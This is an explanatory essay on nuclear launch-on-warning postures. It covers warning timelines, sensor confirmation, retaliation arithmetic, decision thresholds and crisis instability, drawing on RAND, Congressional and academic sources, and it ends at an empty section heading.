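# Launch on warning as a response to doubts about nuclear retaliation

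## What launch on warning is and how many minutes it allows

Launch on warning is a plan for nuclear retaliation in which a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before any of the attacker's warheads has exploded. The United States and the Soviet Union both built the satellites, radars and fast-reacting missiles that such a launch requires, and Russia has kept up the Soviet system. Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, say China is developing a similar posture called early-warning counterstrike. A missile that has left its base is safe from the attack, but somebody has to order the launch within minutes, based on sensor readings, and nobody can recall the missiles.

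Launch on warning is part of nuclear deterrence, in which a state discourages attack by threatening to retaliate. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. The threat depends on enough of the state's weapons surviving an attack, the order to fire reaching them, and enough of their warheads reaching their targets. A government's confidence that all this would happen, called second-strike confidence, affects how long it dares to wait before firing.

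A nuclear weapon's chance of surviving an attack depends partly on where it is based. A silo is a hardened underground tube that holds a single missile. It resists blast, but it cannot move, and an adversary knows where it is. Mobile launchers, which are heavy vehicles that carry missiles, and missile submarines survive by being hard to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) describes mobile launchers and submarines as the most survivable parts of a second-strike force, and adds that AI systems able to locate them reliably would erode states' confidence in them. Unlike missiles, bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false.

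In the American force, the pressure to fire early comes almost entirely from the silos. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group that wants launch on warning abolished, notes that submarines at sea are not vulnerable and so create no such pressure. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) agree in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress, though they want to keep the option. A threatened submarine can take countermeasures, and bombers can relocate if the warning comes early enough, but the United States cannot move its silo missiles even when it sees the threat coming.

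A counterforce attack targets an adversary's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. Its usual purpose is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm the adversary's weapons can do by destroying them first, disrupting their command or intercepting them in flight. Decapitation is a type of counterforce attack that targets the leaders themselves or the communications they would need to order retaliation. Launch on warning is a response to counterforce. If it works, the attacker's warheads hit empty silos, and their accuracy no longer matters.

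### What each posture waits for

A state under missile attack can retaliate at three different moments, each requiring different evidence. Under ride-out, the state absorbs the whole attack and then retaliates with whatever survives. By then the evidence is complete, and leaders may have hours to study it. Under launch after first detonations, the state fires once some warheads have exploded on its territory but while others are still on their way. Under launch on warning, the state fires without waiting for an explosion, relying on satellite and radar reports and on the judgment of the people who read them.

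Each posture also has different requirements. Ride-out needs silos and command posts that can survive a direct attack. Launch after first detonations needs missiles that can fly up through nuclear explosions and commanders who can keep functioning during them. Launch on warning depends almost entirely on sensors and speed, and silo hardness matters little.

American official language blurs these distinctions. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental organization, show that during the Cold War the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both "launch under attack" and "launch on warning" as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. However, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became the posture's best-known critic, told the Archive that the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based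 missiles, used "launch under attack" only for a delayed reaction. Some senior commanders had advance authority to act in an emergency, and they would have had to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction. Chambers and his team abandoned both phrases because of their "conceptual baggage" and wrote "employ before destruction" instead.

Russian has separate terms for the three moments. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, published on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces handwritten corrections from Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet commission that oversaw the arms industry. *Otvetnyy udar*, a retaliatory strike, is ride-out. *Vstrechnyy udar*, roughly a "meeting" strike, comes before any impact and corresponds to launch on warning. The middle term, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, requires that some attacking warheads have already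 reached their targets, according to Khromov. (A "preliminary command" could ready the forces before that, but it did not launch them.) English-language writers have often translated this middle term as "launch on warning". A reader misled by that translation will think a Russian official is describing a launch based on radar and satellite data alone, when the official may mean a launch that waits for a nuclear explosion on Russian soil.

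### From the first plume to an empty silo

The American warning sequence is the best documented. It begins when infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile's exhaust, which they can do almost as soon as its engines ignite. The engines burn for about three minutes. The United States put its first full system of such satellites, the Defense Support Program, into service in the early 1970s and has since added a successor. The satellite data show that something has lifted off, as well as the launch location, the number of objects and their rough direction.

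The difficulty at this stage is distinguishing a launch from the background. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, the headquarters now in charge of American nuclear forces. The manual lists the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites among the things that can resemble a missile. Operators can adjust how readily the system reports a launch, but according to the manual, its potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". American commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad. For an attack on the United States itself, the manual puts unambiguous warning ahead of speed.

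Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States next track the incoming objects and work out where they will land, which is how leaders would learn whether the silos are the target. A radar cannot detect the objects until they climb into its view, however, and it can watch only part of the sky. Under the 2011 manual, a type of sensor can earn the top rating, green, while covering only 75 percent of the area from which a threat might come. In a war that had begun with conventional weapons, an adversary might also have damaged radars and satellites before launching its first nuclear missile. Chambers and his colleagues expect the sensors to be working below strength just when a disarming attack would be most likely.

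The sensor reports then go to analysts, mainly at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. The analysts estimate the scope of the attack and judge how likely the data are to be right, taking the international situation into account. Considering the international situation guards against error in quiet times, when a surprise attack is hard to believe, but it offers much less protection in a crisis and may even make a false report more plausible.

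If the threat still looks real, officers convene a conference by secure voice or video link. Officials and commanders usually confer before bringing in the president, and they can dismiss the warning as false. A conference with the president covers the attack assessment and is supposed to end in a choice among options, most of them prepared long in advance. But Chambers and his colleagues found that most of the people likely to advise a president at such a moment had had minimal exposure to the procedure. Analysts at the aircraft and missile maker McDonnell Douglas wrote in *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the US arms control agency, that after a complete surprise, merely assembling the leadership and working out who was in charge "could consume hours".

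The president alone decides whether to launch and needs nobody else's approval. The president may also decline to fire, wait for more information or choose another response. If the president orders a launch, command centers turn the decision into a short coded order and send it to the launch crews over several routes at once. McDonnell Douglas' analysts allowed four minutes for formatting and sending the order. The main danger at this stage is that the attack has already hit the communications systems. According to the National Security Archive, a mid-1981 report for the Reagan administration described the chance of carrying out a launch under attack with assurance as "extremely low", partly for this reason.

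How long the crews then need has been disputed. The 1971 analysts gave them eleven minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out the order. The figure came from Air Force doctrine, which made crews wait to launch until all had finished their preparations. Blair, who served in a launch crew in the early 1970s, called this a mistake and said the crews needed three minutes at most; eleven may have been the standard a few years earlier. His account deserves more weight than the contractor's number because it is first-hand testimony about the missiles in question.

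Even after launch, a Minuteman, the American silo missile, is highly vulnerable to radiation from a nuclear burst during powered flight. The 1971 analysts estimated that it needed about two and a half minutes to get far enough from its base to survive explosions there. An attacker could therefore try to trap the missiles in their silos by exploding submarine-launched warheads above the missile fields, a tactic planners called pindown.

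Four years later, Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975) wrote in *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a report by the research organization RAND for the Air Force, that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them.

### Why two kinds of sensor, and what the second one costs

Under the American rule, called dual phenomenology, two independent sources using different physical principles must confirm an attack before anybody treats it as real. "Phenomenology" here means the physical effect a sensor detects, which is heat for the satellites and reflected radio waves for the radars. Requiring both helps catch false alarms, such as sunlight that triggers an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo, or an object that looks like a missile on radar but gives off no rocket exhaust.

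Checking satellite warnings against radar reduces the risk of a false alarm because both systems would have to be wrong at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely reporting an attack on a given night. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so that night is one in a million, and the chance that they also agree on the time and place is smaller still. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the probability of matching false alarms "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive notes that later analysts were less certain.

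They had reason to be, since the calculation holds only if the errors are independent. A U.S. Senate report on the false alerts of June 1980 distinguished the sensors that detect a launch from the computer centers and communication links that analyze and distribute the sensor data. A fault in those shared computers, or a deliberate intrusion into them, can put a false attack on a commander's screen even when every sensor is working correctly. A faulty computer chip caused the 1980 alerts. Officers can still telephone the radar sites, though this also takes time, and if the radars have detected nothing, the alarm should be called off.

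Dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, reduces the time left to decide on a response. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, plotted missile flight times against the moments when radars could first detect the missiles. In most of the cases he examined, the United States would have confirmation from both kinds of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Waiting for the second sensor would therefore take up the first five to ten minutes of a half-hour flight. Russia would have less time because its radars stand closer to the targets they protect and American submarines can fire from waters nearby. Its confirmation might come only 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10. Podvig has since called dual phenomenology a luxury that Moscow never really had.

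### The clock

In the early 1960s, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System gave the United States fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, assured a senator in 1961 that this was enough time to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send the order and launch the bombers on alert along with part of the missile force. Satellites later extended the warning to nearly thirty minutes, which is close to the maximum possible because the missiles take only about thirty minutes to arrive.

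The table below shows two attacks on American silos. In the left-hand case, land-based missiles arrive from the Soviet Union or Russia after thirty minutes. In the right-hand case, submarines close to the American coast fire missiles on a flattened path, which McDonnell Douglas' analysts estimated would reach the Minuteman fields in 10 to 12 minutes. The "last useful order" is the latest decision that would still get the American missiles away. It is the attacking missiles' flight time minus the time needed to launch after a decision, assuming that the American missiles are safe once they reach high altitude.

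| Minutes after launch | Land-based missiles, 30-minute flight | Submarine missiles from near the coast, 10- to 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Satellites see the exhaust almost at once | Satellites see the exhaust almost at once |
| 3 to 5 | Satellite evidence only | Last useful order, on the RAND figure of seven minutes |
| 5 to 10 | Radars confirm the attack; assessment and conferences follow | Any radar confirmation now comes too late |
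| 10 to 12 | Assessment and conferences continue | First warheads arrive over the silos |
| 12 to 13 | Last useful order, with the eleven-minute crews of the 1971 study | Only surviving forces can retaliate |
| 20 to 21 | Last useful order, with Blair's three-minute crews | |
| 23 | Last useful order, on the RAND figure | |
| 30 | First warheads reach the silos | |

The most generous figures in the left-hand column leave 13 to 18 minutes between radar confirmation and the last useful order. In that time, analysts must make their assessment, officers and officials must confer, and the president, who may be asleep or traveling, must be found and briefed on the attack and the options. The president has only the remaining time to think. With the slow crews of the 1971 study, the interval shrinks to between two and eight minutes, and the plan is barely feasible.

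Published estimates of the president's share of the time vary a good deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, reports analysts' estimate of less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Blair's figure, in The Japan Times (2017), was at most 10 minutes, and that of NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is at most 12. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves the president two to three minutes at best after the attack has been confirmed as real. All these figures, like those in the table above, were reached by subtraction, and nobody has timed a president during a real attack. They differ largely because each author gives a different number of minutes to the people who act before the president does. A longer check gives those people more time in which they might discover a mistake,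 but it leaves the president less time to decide. An earlier version of Lewis's page, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016), quotes the retired general Michael Hayden as calling the system "designed for speed and decisiveness", and not for debate.

The right-hand column leaves no time for judgment. The 1971 analysts calculated that the Minuteman force could be ready to launch 19 minutes after an attack began, assuming leaders spent no time deciding. By then the submarine missiles would have been overhead for several minutes. The mid-1981 report considered an attack on the command system and found just 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the surface and the first strikes on command posts and communications. No combination of systems and procedures was fast enough. Soviet submarine missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate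 to destroy silos, so on their own they were less of a threat to the missiles in the ground than to the launch order and the missiles' climb to safety after launch.

This close-in attack on the United States has become less likely. Podvig found in 2006 that Russia no longer kept submarines near the American coast, so its submarine missiles would take about 25 minutes to arrive. American submarine missiles could still reach Russia in about 15 minutes or less. Launch on warning therefore gives Russia less time than the United States, and Russia would have little or no time to deliberate unless it was already expecting an attack.

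Even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes in a large-scale attack, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit, as Chambers and his colleagues concede, though they favor better sensors for other reasons. They make an exception for cruise missiles and maneuvering gliders aimed at the leadership, which existing sensors may detect late. In that case, a few extra minutes could let a president escape. A government that wants substantially more time for judgment has to give up the aim of launching its silo missiles before the attacking warheads land.

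### Having the option and relying on it

A state can have the ability to launch on warning without relying on it. The ability requires sensors, missiles ready to fire within minutes, rehearsed crews and a prepared set of targets, all of which are in place in peacetime. If the state could absorb an attack and still retaliate with devastating effect, its leaders can let the last chance to launch before impact pass. Otherwise the state may lose its deterrent by waiting, and it is relying on launch on warning whatever its leaders declare in public.

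American governments have claimed to be able to launch on warning while denying that they rely on it. President Jimmy Carter's directive on nuclear targeting, PD-59, called for plans that would make launch on warning possible but did not make it a policy. Ronald Reagan's directive NSDD-13 stated that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". It also required that Soviet planners remain strongly uncertain about what the United States would do. A later American policy document, which Podvig quotes, likewise says that the country does not need the option for its deterrent to be credible, but that having it complicates Russian calculations.

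The disclaimer is believable in the American case because most of the warheads that would survive a first strike are on submarines at sea. Chambers and his colleagues judge that the pressure to fire the silo missiles early would be high only in a massive counterforce attack that looked likely to succeed. They consider such an attack extremely unlikely. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), a massive launch in under thirty minutes was never a president's only option during the Cold War.

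A policy of not relying on launch on warning does not remove the option. The sensors keep operating, crews keep training, and the plan remains among the options officers would present to a president. Podvig objects to political promises on this subject because they leave the technical capability intact. Leaders could reverse such a promise within minutes, and they would be most tempted to do so if the warning system reported a large attack.

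## Why doubt about retaliation makes early launch attractive

Leaders who receive a report of a large attack will be more tempted to fire if they expect to have little left after waiting. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that bombs deter only if they are likely to arrive, disputing the assumption of many commentators at the time that even ten hydrogen bombs would deter anybody. He listed six hurdles, all of which a retaliatory force has to clear. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defenses, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters.

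A shorter version of the list gives the basic sum:

warheads arriving = weapons held × share surviving × share receiving orders × share getting past defenses

Because the shares multiply, halving any one of them halves the result, and a zero anywhere makes the result zero.

Suppose a hypothetical state has 300 missiles in silos and 100 on mobile launchers, each with one warhead, and every surviving missile receives its launch order. These and the following figures are only illustrative. If 10 percent of the silo missiles and half the mobile ones survive an attack, 80 are left, and defenses that stop half of them let 40 warheads through. If the attacker improves its weapons and defenses so that only 5 percent of the silo missiles and 10 percent of the mobile ones survive, 25 are left, and defenses that stop 80 percent of them let five warheads through. But if the state launches 90 percent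 of its silo missiles on warning, those 270 missiles and the 10 surviving mobile ones deliver 56 warheads through the same improved defenses.

| Attacker | Posture | Missiles that fly | Share past defenses | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Ride-out | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Weaker | Launch on warning | about 320 | 50% | about 160 |
| Stronger | Ride-out | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Stronger | Launch on warning | about 280 | 20% | about 56 |

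Nearly all of the gain comes from the silos. Leitenberg (2026) therefore says that an attacker's real counterforce capability depends partly on whether the victim sits out the attack or launches on warning.

The figure of 56 may well be too low. It assumes that the defenses stop 80 percent of incoming warheads, however many there are, but the defenses have a limited stock of interceptors. If the 20 warheads they stopped out of 25 are the most they can stop, 260 of the 280 get through. Early launch therefore protects the silo missiles and sends enough warheads at once to overwhelm the defenses.

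Early launch cannot prevent losses that come before the warning. If the state also had submarines, and the attacker trailed and sank them before firing its missiles, their warheads would be lost whether or not the state launched early. If sabotage or a first salvo from close offshore cut the leaders off from the launch crews, no launch order would go out and the missiles would be destroyed in their silos. Early launch would also be of little help against a defense that really could stop 99 percent of any number of warheads, which would reduce the 280 to about three.

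An average also doesn't show how likely it is that none of the 25 survivors will get through. A single discovery about how the launchers hide, or how the decoys work, could defeat all of them together. That makes total failure more likely than if each had an independent one-in-five chance, in which case the probability that none would arrive is below half a percent. The defending state fears that the attacker has made such a discovery, and the attacker fears that it has missed something. Wohlstetter thought the attacker had the advantage, because it can watch how its victim performs at each hurdle and choose when to attack.

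### A real version of the sum

Charles Glaser, a political scientist, and Steve Fetter, a specialist in science and security policy, estimated how many Chinese warheads would reach the United States in retaliation for an American attack. When Glaser and Fetter (2016) wrote, China had only about 45 missiles that could reach American cities. About 20 were in silos, and they estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that none of these would survive. They expected the other 25, which were mobile, to survive, but a fifth of those would fail at launch, leaving 20. If the United States fired two interceptors at each warhead, using 40 of the 44 then planned, and each interceptor had a 30 percent chance of a hit, about 10 warheads would get through.

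The estimate depends on what China does. Most of the 20 warheads would arrive if China used decoys and attacked the tracking radars. Far fewer than 25 missiles might survive if it failed to disperse its launchers early in the crisis, or could fire only from prepared sites that American intelligence had already found. The launch order would also have to get through, and little is publicly known about how China would ensure that. China has greatly enlarged its force since the estimate was made, so the totals are out of date, but each step would still reduce the number of warheads that arrive.

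### How accuracy, sensors and defenses reduce the survivors

In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that retaliatory forces are getting easier to destroy. They summarized the argument in International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them. More accurate weapons make hardening less effective, better sensors make hiding harder, and cuts since the Cold War have reduced the numbers.

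Their evidence is strongest on silos. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and Lieber and Press put today's figure at about 90 percent. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press 2023) reports a smaller increase for the land-based Minuteman. Two of its warheads aimed at one Russian silo had a 79 percent chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now. If the invented state's 300 silos were attacked this way, about 63 would survive at the 1985 rate and about 12 at today's.

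Greater accuracy can also let an attacker destroy the same targets while killing fewer civilians. The destructive radius of a nuclear explosion grows only with the cube root of its yield, so a missile that lands twice as close can destroy the same target with an eighth of the explosive power. Press adds that accurate warheads can destroy some hard targets by exploding in the air, which creates little fallout, and that conventional weapons will increasingly be able to destroy such targets. Lower civilian deaths make an attack easier for the attacker to contemplate, and the other state has to take that into account.

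The evidence on mobile missiles is more mixed. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties looking for about 30 Iraqi launchers without a confirmed kill, while Iraq fired 88 missiles. China is far larger than Iraq and better defended. But Glaser and Fetter note that the launcher for China's DF-31A missile was the largest vehicle on Chinese roads, and that a nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher without an exact location. Once found, 25 parked launchers might take as few as 25 weapons to destroy, and launchers moving along a road might take 100 to 300.

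The problem is finding the launchers. Glaser and Fetter estimate that a system of radar satellites able to track launchers across China would cost at least $100 billion. China could counter it with decoys, tunnels and jamming. Small camera satellites are much cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a commercial fleet of 21 that photographs a given place six times a day on average, with 30 times a day planned. Software that learns to pick out launchers in such images would further help the side searching for them. But Fetter and Sankaran also expect the same technologies to help the side hiding them, by offering new means of deception and by replacing a few vulnerable warning and communication satellites with large fleets.

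Missile defense matters most after a counterforce attack has destroyed most of the opponent's weapons. Press argues that better radars now let defenses "mop up" the few that survive. Glaser and Fetter doubt that any American defense could cope with a capable opponent, because interceptors cannot easily distinguish warheads from decoys in space, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion can blind the radars. Both could be right, since a defense that a full salvo would overwhelm may still stop a dozen surviving missiles. This is part of the reason to launch the full salvo before the attack lands.

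Critics have challenged parts of the case that retaliatory forces are vulnerable. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Snyder and Pelopidas said that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were at risk. *Two Myths about Counterforce*, in War on the Rocks, holds that Chinese and Russian forces will stay survivable enough to defeat any attempt at meaningful damage limitation. Green and Long, however, replied to Glaser and Fetter that damage limitation is far more feasible than they conclude. Brendan Green has similarly argued that the nuclear stalemate was fragile during the Cold War and that leaders knew it. Glaser, reviewing Green's book in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), thought the balance had been sturdier.

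None of these critics argues that fixed silos would survive a first strike. A state with most of its warheads in silos therefore has good reason to worry, whether or not submarines and mobile launchers would survive. A state with mobile forces may also lose confidence in its second-strike capability, even if nobody can find those forces, because it cannot tell how well its rival's sensors work.

### How sure a leader would have to be

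When an alarm arrives, leaders can launch or wait. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let G be the value of the retaliation that an early launch would save, compared with riding out the attack. Let C be the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching gains G if the attack is real and costs C if it is not, so on average it is the better choice when

p × G > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + G) > C. The threshold, p*, is therefore

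p* = C / (C + G)

If a mistaken war is a hundred times as bad as losing the ability to retaliate, leaders should launch only when they are more than 99 percent sure that an attack is under way. The threshold falls to 91 percent if a mistaken war is ten times as bad, and to 50 percent if the two are equally bad. No government can put numbers on these harms, so the formula is useful mainly for showing whether a change raises or lowers the threshold.

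Eroding survivability raises G and so lowers the threshold, even though early launch in the example adds only about 51 arriving warheads against the stronger attacker, compared with about 120 against the weaker one. This is because, beyond some number, more warheads add little destruction and presumably little deterrence. Suppose the government thinks it needs 30 warheads to arrive. Against the weaker attacker, 40 arrive if it waits, so it doesn't need the extra ones from an early launch. Against the stronger attacker, five arrive if it waits and 56 if it launches early, so the whole deterrent depends on firing in time. If the defenses then improve until they stop 95 percent of warheads, even an early launch delivers only 14, and G falls again. The temptation to launch early is therefore greatest when the attacker's counterforce is very good and its defenses are good but beatable.

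The appeal of early launch therefore depends on how many surviving warheads a government thinks it needs, and experts disagree widely about that number. McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history", and that leaders would see even one as a catastrophic blunder. By that standard, the five warheads that survive the stronger attack are already a deterrent, and the state has no need to launch early. American planners in the 1960s set a far higher standard, the destruction of at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Press observes that nearly all nuclear-armed governments have rejected the view that a few warheads are enough for their own forces.

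Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, had derived a threshold of the same form decades earlier in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960). He considered a Soviet government deciding whether to strike first because it feared an American attack, and called the probability of attack at which it would be indifferent between striking and waiting the "critical risk". If American forces were very vulnerable, striking first would look much better than being struck, and the critical risk would be low. A Soviet strike might then seem a reasonable response even to the highly ambiguous signals that every warning system occasionally produces. Ellsberg was writing about a first strike, when the other side's weapons are still on the ground, while launch on warning responds to an attack believed to be already in the air, but vulnerability lowers the threshold in both cases.

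The formula also explains why bombers, which can turn back, may take off on a weak warning. For them, C is little more than the cost of the fuel and some alarm on the other side, so the threshold is close to zero. For a missile, C is a nuclear war. Wohlstetter concluded that the decision to fire one would require much clearer evidence, take longer and be less likely to be made at all. He thought that people who imagined missiles would reduce retaliation to pressing a button had overlooked this.

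A government with a low threshold will want a warning system that seldom misses an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more money can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, reducing one generally increases the other.

### Retaliating after deterrence has failed

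The rule assumes that retaliation is worth saving, which is open to doubt. If the attack is real, the warheads will land whether or not the state fires back. Retaliating would kill millions of the attacker's people without saving any of the state's own, and may lead the attacker to destroy cities it had spared. On this view, G is zero or negative, and even a certain warning doesn't justify a launch.

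Retaliation can still protect people if it destroys weapons the attacker has held back. Wohlstetter thought that in a badly planned or accidental war, spoiling attacks combined with defenses might raise the number of American survivors from 50 million to 120 million. This is a reason to target unused forces, but not cities. The argument is weakest against a careful attacker, which will have launched or moved its important weapons.

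The stronger answer is that a posture earns its value before any attack. Ellsberg noted that guaranteeing retaliation could make war so much less likely that it was worth accepting a worse outcome if war came anyway. This calls for a different calculation, which a government makes when it adopts the posture and not when the alarm sounds. Launch on warning pays if

(reduction in the chance of a deliberate attack) × (cost of being attacked) > (added chance of a mistaken launch) × (cost of the war that follows)

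Suppose, for illustration, that launch on warning cuts the chance of a deliberate attack from one in 1,000 a year to one in 2,000, and that a war started by mistake would be as terrible as one started deliberately. Launch on warning is then worth having only if it adds less than a one in 2,000 chance a year of a mistaken launch. Nobody has measured either the reduction in the risk of attack or the added risk of a mistaken launch, and people who disagree about the policy often disagree about which is larger.

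A state adopts launch on warning to deter an attack, but if the attack is real, deterrence has already failed by the time a leader must decide whether to launch. A rival who understands this may doubt that the launch would ever happen. Defenders of the posture can reply that the rival cannot be sure, and that the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter. This is plausible, but if a mere possibility deters, then so does the possibility that a few missiles will survive an attack, and the state needs launch on warning much less than it thought. The argument for the posture works best for a government that believes its rival would gamble both on a launch order never coming and on destroying nearly all the missiles on the ground. Such rivals may exist, but the case is narrow.

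### What else the state could do

A government that doubts its retaliation has other ways to improve the sum. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Remedy | What it raises | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More silo missiles | Weapons held | High | Years |
| Harder silos | Share surviving | High | Years |
| Mobile launchers | Share surviving | High, including guards and crews | Years |
| Missile submarines | Share surviving | Very high | A decade or more |
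| Delegated launch authority | Share receiving orders | Almost nothing | At once |
| Launch on warning | Silo missiles that escape, and warheads facing the defenses at once | Low if sensors and ready missiles exist | Fast if they exist, otherwise years |

Building more missiles used to protect a state's ability to retaliate better than it does now. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual view that lower limits on missiles are safer, because what matters is how many survive a first strike. Suppose a state needs 50 surviving missiles and each attacking warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo. To cut 100 missiles to 50, the attacker needs 100 warheads. To cut 200 to 50, it needs two per silo, or 400 in all, and to cut 400 to 50, it needs three per silo, or 1,200. The attacker therefore has to add many more warheads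 than the defender adds missiles. But if greater accuracy raises each warhead's chance to 90 percent, one per silo leaves only 40 of the 400 missiles, and the defender loses that advantage. Such accuracy also defeats attempts to protect the silos with more concrete.

New missiles can also increase the danger by frightening the other side. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. Few would survive a Soviet attack, so they would add little to retaliation, but they would do great damage if the United States fired first. Soviet leaders would therefore need less evidence to decide that they should strike.

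Mobile weapons force an attacker to search for them, which can take more resources than moving them. But Wohlstetter worried about peacetime accidents and the politics of driving nuclear weapons on public roads. Glaser and Fetter describe China keeping its launchers in garrison and its warheads in separate storage, which was safer from day to day but left the whole force exposed until it dispersed. Dispersing early in a crisis might convince the other side that war was coming, but if the force waited, an attack might come before it could disperse.

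Submarines are the usual recommendation for securing retaliation, and they have worked well for the United States, but other states may wait a long time for the same protection. Glaser and Fetter judged China's Jin-class submarines to be about as noisy as Soviet submarines of the 1970s, and calculated that the Jin-class would need 11 to 15 days at sea to bring Los Angeles within range. They doubted that China could, within a couple of decades, build submarines quiet enough to evade American forces reliably, although longer-range missiles would let it keep its submarines in defended waters near home. Press warns all states against relying on submarines alone, because during parts of the Cold War the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine, and the Soviet Union often did not know how vulnerable it was.

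Delegated authority is the one remedy that is clearly faster and cheaper than launch on warning. Leaders can allow commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital, which makes decapitation much less useful. But delegation also lets more people start a nuclear war, perhaps because they have misread an order or believe their own missiles are about to be hit, and it doesn't protect the missiles from being destroyed in an attack. The RAND paper *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argued for the opposite approach, in which weapons are fired only on a positive signal, sent by a system that can survive an attack.

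For a state that already has silos, satellites and radars, launch on warning looks cheaper and easier than these alternatives. The state does not have to find new sites, design a submarine or delegate the launch decision to a military officer. A state without a warning system has much more to do, though Glaser and Fetter thought China could manage even that. However, budgets do not include the risk of a mistaken launch, and a comparison that omits this risk will always favor launch on warning.

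Press takes the danger to survivability very seriously but does not think it makes launch on warning necessary. He recommends a varied force, partly mobile and partly hardened, so that an attacker has to solve several problems at once and the defender does not have to assume the worst about every ambiguous signal. Schelling made a similar case in his December 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, where he called for forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory". This is good advice for a rich state with time to follow it, but it is less useful to a state that has just discovered its silos are vulnerable and will not have quiet submarines for another fifteen years.

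### Use-or-lose pressure and reciprocal fear

Use-or-lose pressure is the incentive to fire weapons early because an attack might soon destroy them. It can arise before any warning, even if only one side's weapons are vulnerable. Glaser and Fetter considered a war over Taiwan in which China planned to use a few nuclear weapons to make the United States back down. If Chinese leaders feared that an American strike would soon take that option away, they would feel pressure to use it earlier. Glaser and Fetter thought this pressure was probably much weaker than the pressure that worried Cold War strategists, because China could not destroy much of the American force by striking first.

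The stronger state can face time pressure too. As a crisis deepens, the weaker state disperses its launchers and perhaps delegates launch authority, which makes it harder to disarm. If the stronger state's leaders believe nuclear war is likely, they may want to attack before they lose the chance to disarm it, and they may read the dispersal as preparation for an attack. Each side's precautions then make the other think it has less time to act. Glaser and Fetter considered an American strike early in a crisis extremely unlikely, but they expected this sequence of events to make one more likely.

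The situation is worse when both sides are vulnerable. Wohlstetter compared this situation to a gun duel in a Western, in which the only reasonable hope of surviving is to shoot first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could lead two rational players who understood their predicament into a war that neither wanted. In the "multiplier" effect he examined, one state fears that the other will attack. The other knows this and sees that the first might strike out of fear, which gives it a reason to strike first. The first state can follow this reasoning as well.

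A simplified calculation, which is not Schelling's own model, shows how the effect might work. If each side starts with a 5 percent chance of attacking and adds half of whatever chance it sees in the other, each side's chance rises by 2.5 percentage points, then by 1.25, and eventually settles at 10 percent. If each side adds four-fifths, the chance settles at 25 percent. If each adds the whole amount, the chance keeps rising. Real governments do not react by a fixed fraction, and one that is confident it can retaliate need not react at all. Ellsberg suggested that the interaction matters most when both sides have a low critical risk, meaning that both are vulnerable.

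Launch on warning reduces some reciprocal fears and adds others. A rival that expects to hit empty silos has less to gain by attacking, so the state has less reason to fear a planned attack and less reason to strike first itself. This advantage over leaving vulnerable missiles in their silos during an attack is the best argument for the posture in a crisis. But the rival now has to worry about false alarms from the state's sensors as well as the state's intentions. Striking first would not remove that danger, since the missiles would already be gone. The rival can try to reassure the state that no attack is coming, or prepare to launch on warning too.

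## The American debate over vulnerable missiles

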